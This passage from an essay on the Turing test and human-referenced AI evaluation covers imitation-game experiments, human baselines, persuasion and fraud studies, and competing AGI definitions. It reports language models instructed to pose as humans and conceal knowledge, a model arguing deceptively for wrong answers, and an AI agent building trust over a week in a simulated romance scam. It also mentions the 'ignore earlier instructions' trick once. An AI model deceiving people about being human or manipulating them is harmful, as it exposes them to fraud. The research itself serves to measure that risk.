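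Hayes and Ford also found faults in the game as an experiment. It tests for the absence of a difference, but an interrogator may fail to find a difference because the questions were bad. Only complete success counts, so researchers can't use the game to measure how far they have to go. The machine also has to win a contest, which takes more than ordinary conversation. Hayes and Ford concluded that the game would produce "an artificial con artist", because the machine must monitor the impression it makes and conceal any inhuman talent.

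In 1991 the first Loebner Prize competition ran a restricted version of the Turing test, with cash for the program that seemed most human. One winning program sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at a human typist's speed. Some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-informed paragraphs. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1993) found that the competition had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. Eugene Goostman, a later chatbot that some people declared had passed the test in 2014, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy so that judges would excuse its bad English and its ignorance.

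### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego have since run the game much more carefully. They released their first results in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), and added a longer experiment in the journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026).

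In each game, an interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with two witnesses at once, one human and one machine. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

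The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Two of the models each played with two *prompts*, or sets of written instructions. The plain prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it useful facts such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona because it had done best in a trial of five prompts and seven models.

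The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score about 50%.

| Machine and prompt | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | 36% |
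| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | 21% |

This design deals with some of Hayes and Ford's complaints. Interrogators usually caught ELIZA, so they were trying and could detect a weak machine. The percentages also measure partial success. In both groups, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human significantly more than 50% of the time. This is a positive finding that doesn't depend on failing to detect a difference, because interrogators could tell the model from the people but usually mistook it for the human.

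Turing forecast that interrogators would make the right identification no more than 70% of the time. Even GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt met that threshold, since interrogators identified the human only 64% of the time. ELIZA missed it by seven percentage points.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games. 205 people played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so its successor, GPT-5, replaced it. With the persona prompt, interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Tripling the time therefore did not enable interrogators to reliably tell either language model from a human. No language model played the longer game without the persona, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-5 needed it.

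### What interrogators listened for

Turing imagined questions about poetry, chess and arithmetic. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most common reasons they gave for their verdicts concerned style, such as a typing error or a casual turn of phrase, followed by how smoothly the conversation had gone.

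Better clues came from typing nonsense or trying a standard trick for derailing a chatbot, such as ordering it to ignore its earlier instructions, but few interrogators did so. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least effective, which counts against French's proposal, at least when amateurs apply it in five minutes. One of the more reliable reasons for calling a witness human was that the witness didn't know something.

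A Finnish experiment found the same weakness. Segersven and Henttonen expected a model to do worse in Finnish because models are trained on less of it and everyday spoken Finnish differs so much from the written language. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the instructions that human players received and had it write its own role prompt. Their only other instruction was to match the length of the human's answers. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the judges' 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. When judges relied on language, especially on colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, they were wrong more often than right.

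This result weakens Jones and Bergen's inference, from the plain prompt's poor results, that even strong models can't easily work out for themselves how to seem human. A newer model apparently could. But 36 games are few, so Hayes and Ford's warning about null results applies fully. The Finnish figures would also fit judges who were right about two times in three over many more games. Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing because its judges did not do significantly better than chance, and it is easier to meet that standard with fewer games.

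### Intelligence or humanlikeness

These scores have doubtful construct validity as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4.5's score rose from 36% to 73% when Jones and Bergen changed its instructions. Its training was the same in both cases, so its knowledge of subjects such as mathematics and history had not changed.

Prompts affect scores on other tests too, and a good prompt can bring out an ability that a bad one leaves hidden. Jones and Bergen defend their prompt on similar grounds, arguing that every program needs instructions of some kind and that a developer could train the same behaviour into the model. This is a fair defence of the claim that the models passed, but it doesn't support the claim that passing measures intelligence, because the persona prompt also told the model not to show wide knowledge. Hiding knowledge can raise the score on this test, whereas it would lower a student's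 mark on an exam.

GPT-4o scored 21% and ELIZA scored 23%. A measure of intelligence should put GPT-4o far ahead, because it can write working programs and explain a legal contract, while ELIZA mostly turns the user's words into questions. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI.

Jones and Bergen accept much of this and suggest that the test measures humanlikeness. But real people lost to GPT-4.5 in most games, and a person can hardly fail to be humanlike. The interrogators compared each witness's behaviour with their own ideas of how people and machines behave. Those ideas vary between groups, which may be why the same LLaMa persona scored 45% with students and 65% with Prolific participants. They also change over time, so careful spelling might start to look human if chatbots become known for slang and typing errors.

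Turing wrote in 1948, in a passage Rapaport quotes, that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself.

### The case for the test

The imitation game still has advantages over most benchmarks. A model may have seen a benchmark's questions in training, but an interrogator can ask new questions and follow up on weak answers. Turing compared this to an oral exam, which shows whether a student has understood a subject or learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would work as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet, and the player answers that it wouldn't scan.

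Shieber (2004) illustrates the logic of an imitation test with the measurement of length. To find out whether something is a metre long, you hold it against an object you take to be a metre long and see whether you can tell their lengths apart. Harnad's *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (1992) also defends indistinguishability as a scientific criterion. But the comparison only works if the observer looks at the relevant property. An interrogator who compares two witnesses by their punctuation learns little about their intelligence, just as an observer who compared two rods by colour would learn nothing about their length.

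Jones and Bergen argue that tricks alone can't explain a pass, because the machine must seem more human than half of the real people it meets. This argument would be convincing if interrogators had probed hard, but most of them chat about their day and judge by style, so a machine may need little more than a good imitation of style to pass.

The value of a pass depends on who judges and how. Rapaport argues that there is no single Turing Test, only many tests of the same general kind. He separates *credulous* judges, ordinary people who have a friendly conversation, from *incredulous* ones, experts who probe aggressively for missing abilities. By his account, language models have convinced credulous judges but generally not incredulous ones. He would ask whether a system passes consistently across many tests and judges.

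The best-known attempt to write stricter rules came out of a bet. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the terms on which the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass by the end of 2029. Three judges each interview the computer and three people, for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer must meet two conditions:

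- At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
- When the judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

Two hours is eight times as long as Jones and Bergen's longer games, and long enough for the patient questioning that French had in mind. But a committee appoints the judges "using its best judgment", and the rules don't require them to be experts. With only three judges, luck also plays a large part. If each judge simply guessed "human" three times in four, because three of the four candidates are human, the computer would meet the first condition 84% of the time. The ranking makes a lucky pass less likely. Repeated trials would too, and the rules require at least three in a session, but they don't specify how many the computer must win. Forecasting questions that include a Turing test among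 their conditions need to settle the same details.

### Conversation as one piece of evidence

In an early 2026 comment in *Nature*, "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?", Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks answered yes. (Leon Bergen is not Benjamin Bergen, who ran the experiments with Jones.) They described three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence, as Erika Johnson reported for their university, and did not rest their case on the Turing test. The lowest tier includes adequate conversation and basic literacy, the middle tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They held that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much less evidence.

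Several replies disputed the inference from behaviour to intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that developers can game a behavioural test, as the chatbot Eugene Goostman showed, and that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts. Gaming is a serious problem for the lowest tier but less so for the middle one, because a chatbot can't solve an olympiad problem by giving a false age and misspelling words. The news-source experiment raises a more serious difficulty, because models that agree with people on familiar cases may not agree with them on uncertain ones.

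Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, makes the more sweeping argument that we can explain language models' behaviour without any need for intelligence, because we know they are built to predict the next piece of text. We have no such alternative explanation for humans. But a complete account of someone's neurons might also explain everything they say, and few people would conclude that the person had no intelligence. Rapaport draws this parallel between neurons and statistical prediction. Maudlin's argument is more modest than Vannacci's and harder to dismiss. He says that knowing a team of engineers built something to produce humanlike text is relevant evidence, just as knowing a shop sells wax fruit is a reason to look twice at an apple.

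*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to Chen and his colleagues, objects more to their question than to their argument. It also criticizes them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence", which need not mean the same thing. Under OpenAI's charter, for example, AGI has to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which no conversation can establish.

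### What a pass implies about danger

Passing an imitation test is direct evidence that a machine has the worrying ability to make someone believe something false. Jones said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that for the models the test is "a game about lying". A program that can do this cheaply and at scale is useful to anyone who wants strangers' votes, money or identity numbers, a harm that deserves separate treatment. Jones and Bergen found no group that was reliably hard to fool. Age, knowledge of language models and frequent use of chatbots did not consistently predict who would spot the machine.

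The score may even understate the risk of being fooled. Interrogators knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine and could compare it with a real person, whereas someone who receives a friendly message from a stranger has neither advantage. But a successful fraud can take weeks of conversation and end with a request for money, and 15 minutes of small talk doesn't test that. Jones and Bergen suggest testing this with games of an hour or more.

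For most other dangers, the result is very weak evidence, whether the model passes or fails. Interrogators seldom asked about technical subjects, and the persona prompt discouraged the model from displaying expertise, so a pass can't show whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. A failure doesn't show that a model is safe either, because the result can change with the prompt while the model's knowledge stays the same. GPT-4.5 failed with the plain prompt and passed with the persona prompt.

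## When is comparison with humans useful, and when does it mislead?

Someone who gives up the imitation game can still compare a machine's results with people's, using a human-referenced measure.

### What the comparison is good for

A benchmark score means little without a human score to compare it with. A model that correctly answers 75% of a set of questions about photographs may be doing well or badly, depending on how well people do. Some testers now also describe a model by the length of task it can finish, measured in the hours a skilled person would need.

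Comparison with people also helps an employer decide whether a machine could do a job as well as the current employee and for less money. Researchers have reason to target human abilities too because, as the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) points out in *The Turing Trap*, a task that people already do is clearly possible and probably useful, while a professor who invents a completely new task for a graduate student can't be sure that it is either.

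Many laws and institutions assume human abilities too. Courts often judge carelessness by what a reasonable person would have done, and licensing boards set exams that a competent practitioner should pass. Other rules work only because people are slow. A website can open accounts with little checking if each form takes a person five minutes, but not if a program can complete thousands an hour. So it matters when machines match people at such a task, even if nothing special happens inside the machine at that point.

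### Setting a human baseline

A *human baseline* is the score that people get on a test, for comparison with a machine's. It depends on which people take the test, how many take it, how hard they try and what tools they have. Benchmark designers often leave out these details. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks for answering questions about images. Of these papers, 52 reported no human score and another 28 gave one without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit.

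To test how much such details matter, they gave 153 people questions from ten of these benchmarks, varying how long participants saw the image and whether the question came before or after it. In the main study, each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

| What participants saw | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image for 80 milliseconds, then the question | 66.9% |
| Question, then the image for 80 milliseconds | 68.7% |
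| Image for as long as they liked, then the question | 75.8% |
| Question, then the image for as long as they liked | 81.0% |

Of the 20 models that Kang and colleagues tested, 13 beat the people who had the least time to look, but only six beat those who had the most. A company could truthfully call some of these models better or worse than humans, depending on how long the humans had to look.

The most surprising result was on V*, a benchmark about small details in large images. Its designers had reported a human score of 98.95%, but participants in the new study scored no more than 60.6% under any condition. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the new study used only a sample of the questions and fewer answer options, though fewer options should have made the questions easier. Participants probably scored lower because they couldn't zoom in, so some details may have been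 too small to see on their screens. If a model beats people under those conditions, the reason may be that they couldn't see the details.

Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first, giving them unlimited time, and using the same questions and scoring for people and models. They call the result a standard reference, not a ceiling on what humans can do.

For dangerous knowledge, the choice of people to compare a model with matters even more than the viewing conditions. A model that beats biology students working from memory could still be far behind a specialist with a search engine. Developers following *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain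 why.

Comparisons with humans can also mislead when the humans lack motivation. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) note in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* that many earlier studies of persuasion didn't pay people for succeeding. An AI might have won those comparisons only because its human rivals weren't trying.

The right baseline depends on the claim being tested. To find out whether a model could replace paralegals, a tester should compare it with working paralegals who have their usual software. If the question is whether the model would help a criminal, it is better to compare it with what that criminal could do without it.

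### Human likeness as a dangerous capability

A *dangerous capability* is an ability that could contribute to severe harm, through misuse or the system's own actions. Passing for human is one such ability, and persuading people is another. A program can persuade people without passing for human, because it can persuade someone who knows it is a program.

Liu and colleagues measured persuasion in an online quiz with 1,242 participants. Of these, 354 acted as persuaders and the rest took the quiz, either alone, with a human persuader or with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each question had two answers, and the persuader had to argue for the right one on some questions and the wrong one on others, in random order. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner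 might be a person or an AI, and that its advice might not help.

Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, against 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude led by 3.5 percentage points (88.6% to 85.1%) when the persuaders argued for the right answer, and by about three times as much (45.7% to 35.4%) when they argued deceptively for the wrong one. These percentages overstate how many people changed their minds, equally for Claude and the humans, because some would have chosen the same answers anyway. Claude's influence faded over repeated questions, while the human persuaders' influence did not.

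The human persuaders had a reason to try, but they were ordinary participants, not professional salespeople. Other experiments have had different results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier studies and found no significant overall difference between models and people, with an average gap of 0.02 standard deviations. Results seemed to depend on the model, the conversation design and the subject. The average is a fair answer to whether language models in general are more persuasive than people, but it is less useful for judging the risk of fraud, because a fraudster can choose whichever model and approach work best.

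Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied a fraud in which criminals befriend someone over weeks of messages and then push them into a fake investment. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged messages with a person who had six hours of training and with an AI agent, believing that both were people. Both partners followed the same general plan for building trust, and on the last day each asked the participant to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of participants, while the human partners persuaded 18%. Participants also reported trusting the agent more.

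With so few participants, the difference comes to about six people. The agent and the humans also recommended different apps, for different reasons. Real fraudsters have months of practice, so Gressel and colleagues expect them to do better than these human partners did.

When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. By that measure the agent failed an imitation test badly, but it had just spent a week winning the same people's trust, when nobody had given them a reason to suspect an AI. Gressel and colleagues attribute the correct answers to hindsight. This supports the suspicion that the imitation game, whose judges know to look for a machine, understates the risk of deception.

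Impersonating a particular person is harder than passing as human. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to imitate one member of the team, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with two partners and had to pick the real one. In 7 of 10 rounds they chose the system over a friend imitating the same person, but in 13 of 20 they chose the real person over the system. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance. Comparing the system with a friend is still a good test, because a friend is about the best human impostor anyone is likely to meet in a chat. Voices may be easier to fake. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 participants listened to recordings of scam calls and judged whether each voice was human or synthetic. They were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

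These experiments share the features that made the imitation game a poor measure of intelligence. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt, with its slang, raised a model's score without adding to its knowledge. Researchers measuring intelligence should try to remove that effect, but those measuring the risk of impersonation should keep it, because a fraudster can write the same instructions and the victim will judge by the same slang. People's mistaken ideas about how machines talk are also part of the risk.

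Human performance is a sensible threshold here as well. In one scam operation that Gressel and colleagues examined, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and gaining their trust by message. An agent that was as convincing as those workers but much cheaper would let the same gang pursue far more people, so a finding that AI and humans are equally persuasive is not reassuring.

### What a single scale hides

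Phrases like "below human level" and "superhuman" suggest a single scale of ability with humans at one point on it. Brynjolfsson avoids "human-level" for this reason. He notes that chimpanzees can beat people at tests of short-term memory, but this doesn't place them above us on any general scale.

Suppose testers score ten tasks so that a typical professional gets 100 on each. One system scores 100 on all ten. Another scores 190 on five tasks and 10 on the other five. Both average 100, the human level, but only the first could take over a job that requires all ten tasks. The second would fail at half of them, yet it could be much more dangerous if one of its strong tasks is finding flaws in software. Instead of the average, an employer should look at a system's lowest score on an essential task, and a security agency should look at its highest score on a harmful one.

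A job consists of many tasks, and AI may be able to do only some of them. Brynjolfsson gives the example of a radiologist, whose job includes 26 tasks besides reading scans, such as comforting a worried patient. In 2018 he and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. The technology has changed a great deal since then, but checking a job task by task is still better than asking whether AI has reached "human level".

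Models perform unevenly partly because of how developers train them. At a Cambridge conference for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths explained that models tend to do better on types of tasks that are common in their training data, and when the right answer is a likely piece of text. Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl, in *From Imitation to Insight*, recommend testing models on pairs of tasks that differ only in these respects. Two such tasks might look equally hard to a person but differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

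People and models can make different mistakes even when their scores are equal. In the study of image questions, each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong under the best viewing conditions. The people's mistakes were mostly about small details in crowded scenes, while the models' were spread over many kinds of question. This difference helps when a person checks a model's work, since a checker who makes the same mistakes as the model won't catch them.

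### How the yardstick affects what people build

A measure of progress also becomes a target, and Brynjolfsson worries that human ability is a poor one for the economy. He distinguishes between *automation*, in which a machine does what a worker already does, and *augmentation*, in which a machine lets people do something new. Augmented workers are still needed, so they can bargain for a share of the gains. If machines replace them instead, they lose that power and may then lack the political influence to get it back, which Brynjolfsson calls the *Turing Trap*.

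He argues that automation also produces less value in the long run. If engineers in ancient Greece had automated every existing job, the Greeks would have had plenty of clay pots and bloodletting, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. About 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

Several groups nevertheless have reasons to prefer automation. Researchers like goals they know are possible. Managers can swap a machine into one existing task and easily measure the savings, whereas redesigning a whole business is slow and risky. The US tax system also encourages automation by taxing wages more heavily than income from capital. In 2021, the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

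"The Turing Trap" has less to do with Turing's test than its title suggests. A robot cashier can replace a human one without fooling anyone, so the trap comes from using human jobs as the target, not from imitation itself. The same model can also automate one person's work and augment another's, and Brynjolfsson admits that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. His strongest point is that if funding and prestige go to those who match people at existing tasks, fewer researchers will look for tasks that nobody can do yet.

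Companies have commercial reasons to make AI seem human in manner. In Forward's *Imitation and Intelligence*, a report on the same Cambridge conference, the philosopher Henry Shevlin describes an "anthropomimetic turn", a trend towards deliberately designing AI to seem human, which he regards as a commercial aim and not a scientific one. A chat window turned a language model into a product with a worldwide market, and companion apps go further by offering friendship or romance. A developer can therefore make a product seem more like a person without intending to test its intelligence.

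### Tests without a ladder

In August 2026, *Science* published "The next Turing tests", by José Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues. Hernández-Orallo had argued in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (2020) that humans should no longer serve as the model for machines to imitate or as the judges. The new article brings people back as those whom AI helps or harms. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA), it proposes to judge AI from three standpoints: diversity, partnership and systemicity.

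A school choosing an AI tutor could judge it by diversity, partnership and systemicity. *Diversity* concerns whether the system's strengths and weaknesses suit its role. The tutor has to be right about algebra and good at spotting a pupil's misunderstanding, but it doesn't need to know case law. *Partnership* concerns whether working with the system makes people more capable. The school would want to know whether pupils can still solve problems alone after a year with the tutor. *Systemicity* concerns the wider effects on society, such as whether schools in poor areas replace teachers with software while schools in richer areas have both.

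The school could check the tutor's algebra before buying it, but it would need months or years to learn about the other effects, and those effects might differ at another school. These standpoints are therefore better suited to deciding how to use AI than to establishing when it has progressed. They also still require human baselines, because finding out whether the tutor helps means comparing its pupils with pupils who have a human teacher or no tutor.

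### Whether to give up on "AGI"

Some critics want to abandon the concept of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call it a vague term whose definitions mostly suit the people trying to build it. They argue that promises of AGI attract public money and excuse companies from accounting for present harms. One example they give is the argument that we needn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. They also think such promises helped motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives had passed shortly before they wrote.

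In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the shared term makes researchers appear to agree about what they are building when they don't, and that the promise of a general system lets them put off deciding which tasks it should do and for whom. The paper compares this to a debt, because the postponed work gets harder with time. It recommends pursuing many specific goals instead, spreading computing power more evenly among them, and giving more disciplines and communities a say in choosing them.

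Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that a better definition of AGI might fix some of these problems, but they doubt it would be enough, partly because "intelligence" and "general" sound so impressive that people would keep associating them with utopias and disasters. If the field insists on a common goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings, which is admirable but even vaguer than AGI.

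These arguments work better against AGI as a goal than against AGI as a term. Researchers who pursue different goals still need a name for machines that can do most human work, if only to argue about when they might arrive. Researchers also can't end the use of the term by themselves. In autumn 2026, after OpenAI announced an "AGI era", Live Science asked in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* whether the company's GPT-6 Astra model had demonstrated general intelligence. Readers needed experts willing to discuss what the term meant.

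Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a strong consensus on one goal may sometimes be crucial, for example to coordinate a response to the climate crisis. "Climate change" is a broad label, and governments made it usable by agreeing on narrower measures such as degrees of warming. "AGI" could work the same way if people who used it in a forecast or contract also stated which tasks they meant, which humans they were comparing the machine with, and who would check.

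## Why do definitions of general intelligence disagree about the same system?

In September 2026, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and the president of OpenAI both said they thought a model called GPT-6 Astra was AGI. By then researchers had spent about two decades trying to define general intelligence precisely enough to check such a claim. Four of their most influential definitions are all based on capability, but they measure different things, so one system can do well under one definition and badly under another.

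### Reward in every possible environment

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published the most abstract of the four in 2007. They boiled some seventy informal definitions of intelligence down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then wrote this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

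- π (pi) is the agent, described as a rule for choosing its next action from everything it has seen so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, scaled so that the total reward in each is at most 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
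- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about a millionth, so a perfect score in one 10-bit environment adds as much as perfect scores in 1,024 environments of 20 bits each. A program that plays superb chess and does nothing else scores very low, because chess is only one environment and takes a fairly long program to describe.

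Nobody can compute this number. Suppose you have a 500-bit program that simulates some environment. To be sure that no shorter program would do, you would have to run all the shorter ones, and some of them would run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs those are, so you can only put an upper limit on K. The sum also includes infinitely many environments. Legg and a colleague later estimated the score of some simple agents by testing them on randomly generated short programs, but that is very different from testing a language model.

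Even the ideal version of the formula depends on which programming language people choose, because the language affects how long a program is. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a contrived choice of language can make any agent that a computer could run look almost maximally intelligent. The formula would rank agents if someone could calculate it, but it also sets no threshold at which an agent becomes "general".

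### How efficiently a system learns

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, that skill is the wrong thing to count. Developers can buy skill by adding training data or by building the solution into the program. A chess program that has played ten million games will beat a beginner who has played ten, but the beginner has learned far more per game. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weighting terms, his measure is an average, over a range of tasks, of

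generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

*Priors* are what the system already had that helps with the task, and *experience* is what it gained from practice. *Generalization difficulty* is how far the test differs from anything it practised on. Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet used the lengths of shortest programs in his definitions, so his formula is no easier to compute than theirs. He built a test to use in its place.

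The test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the test's private puzzles. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, includes only puzzles that at least two untrained members of the public had solved. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle. Every puzzle can therefore be solved by some people, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

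The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner a year later scored 91.25%. Another entrant trained a model from scratch with only 76 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), a tiny fraction of the number in a leading language model. It scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, which uses different puzzles from the private one. Nobody would call such a small model a general intelligence, so a system can evidently have a fair amount of skill at these puzzles without much other ability.

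In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-3. It replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. An AI that takes far more actions than the baseline to finish a level has learned less efficiently.

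Counting actions comes closer to Chollet's definition than counting correct answers, since each action adds to the system's experience. But it covers only the experience gained inside the game. A language model has already been trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, and the relevant part of that training also belongs in the denominator of Chollet's formula.

### A grid of levels

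*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a grid instead of a single threshold for AGI. The paper reviews nine earlier definitions and concludes that a good one should count what a system can do, regardless of the process it uses or whether anyone has deployed it. One axis of the grid is performance, compared with people who have the relevant skill. The other is generality, divided into "narrow" and "general".

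| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
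| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

Two people who disagree about whether AGI is here may have different rows of the grid in mind. Morris and colleagues think most older definitions correspond roughly to Competent AGI, while OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional AGI.

To reach a level on the grid, a general system has to perform at that level on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues don't define "most", and neither did Müller and Bostrom in "most human professions". A system might be at the 95th percentile on 60% of tasks and at the 20th percentile on the rest. It would be an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but if "most" means nine tasks in ten, it would only be Emerging, the label ChatGPT got three years ago. The rating also depends on which tasks are on the list. Morris and colleagues described what a suitable set of tests should look like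 but didn't build one, and they call their own placements approximate.

### A profile of the human mind

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities. Psychologists developed it from a century of test results by grouping tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. The definition takes ten broad abilities from the theory and gives each a weight of 10%. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

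| Domain (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

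Long-term memory storage means learning new things from experience and retaining them, as when an assistant remembers a month later how you like your letters laid out. Both models scored zero on it. Retrieval includes not making facts up.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so testers can use new questions and developers can't train on the answers. They also say that the score doesn't cover physical skills or directly predict which jobs machines will take over.

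The weights are harder to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten domains equally to favour breadth, which is reasonable, but this makes the speed of simple operations count as much as all of mathematics. Someone who associates a good education with knowledge, literacy and mathematics might give those three domains 20% each and divide the other 40% equally among the remaining seven. GPT-5 would then score 74% with the same answers. Measurement invariance is also a problem, because the ten domains describe how abilities vary among people, and the same tests may not measure the same abilities in machines.

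Legg, who had already contributed to a formula and a grid, has since co-authored a Google DeepMind paper proposing a similar scheme, this time a profile. Fortune (2026) reports that the paper, from March 2026, lists ten cognitive faculties and proposes testing AI on all of them.

### Adding up the scores

A single score for general intelligence requires a rule for combining results, and the rule can matter as much as the tests. Suppose one system scores 70 out of 100 in all ten domains, and another scores 100 in seven domains and 0 in three. Both average 70, but a rule that uses the lowest domain score gives the first system 70 and the second 0.

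| Rule | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 70 | 70 |
| Minimum | 70 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 70 | 0 |

To get the *geometric mean* of ten scores, you multiply them and take the tenth root. A single zero makes the result zero, and very low scores pull it down sharply. If the uneven system scored 1 instead of 0 in its three weak domains, its geometric mean would be 25. If it scored 10 in those domains, its geometric mean would double to 50, while its average would rise only from 70.3 to 73.

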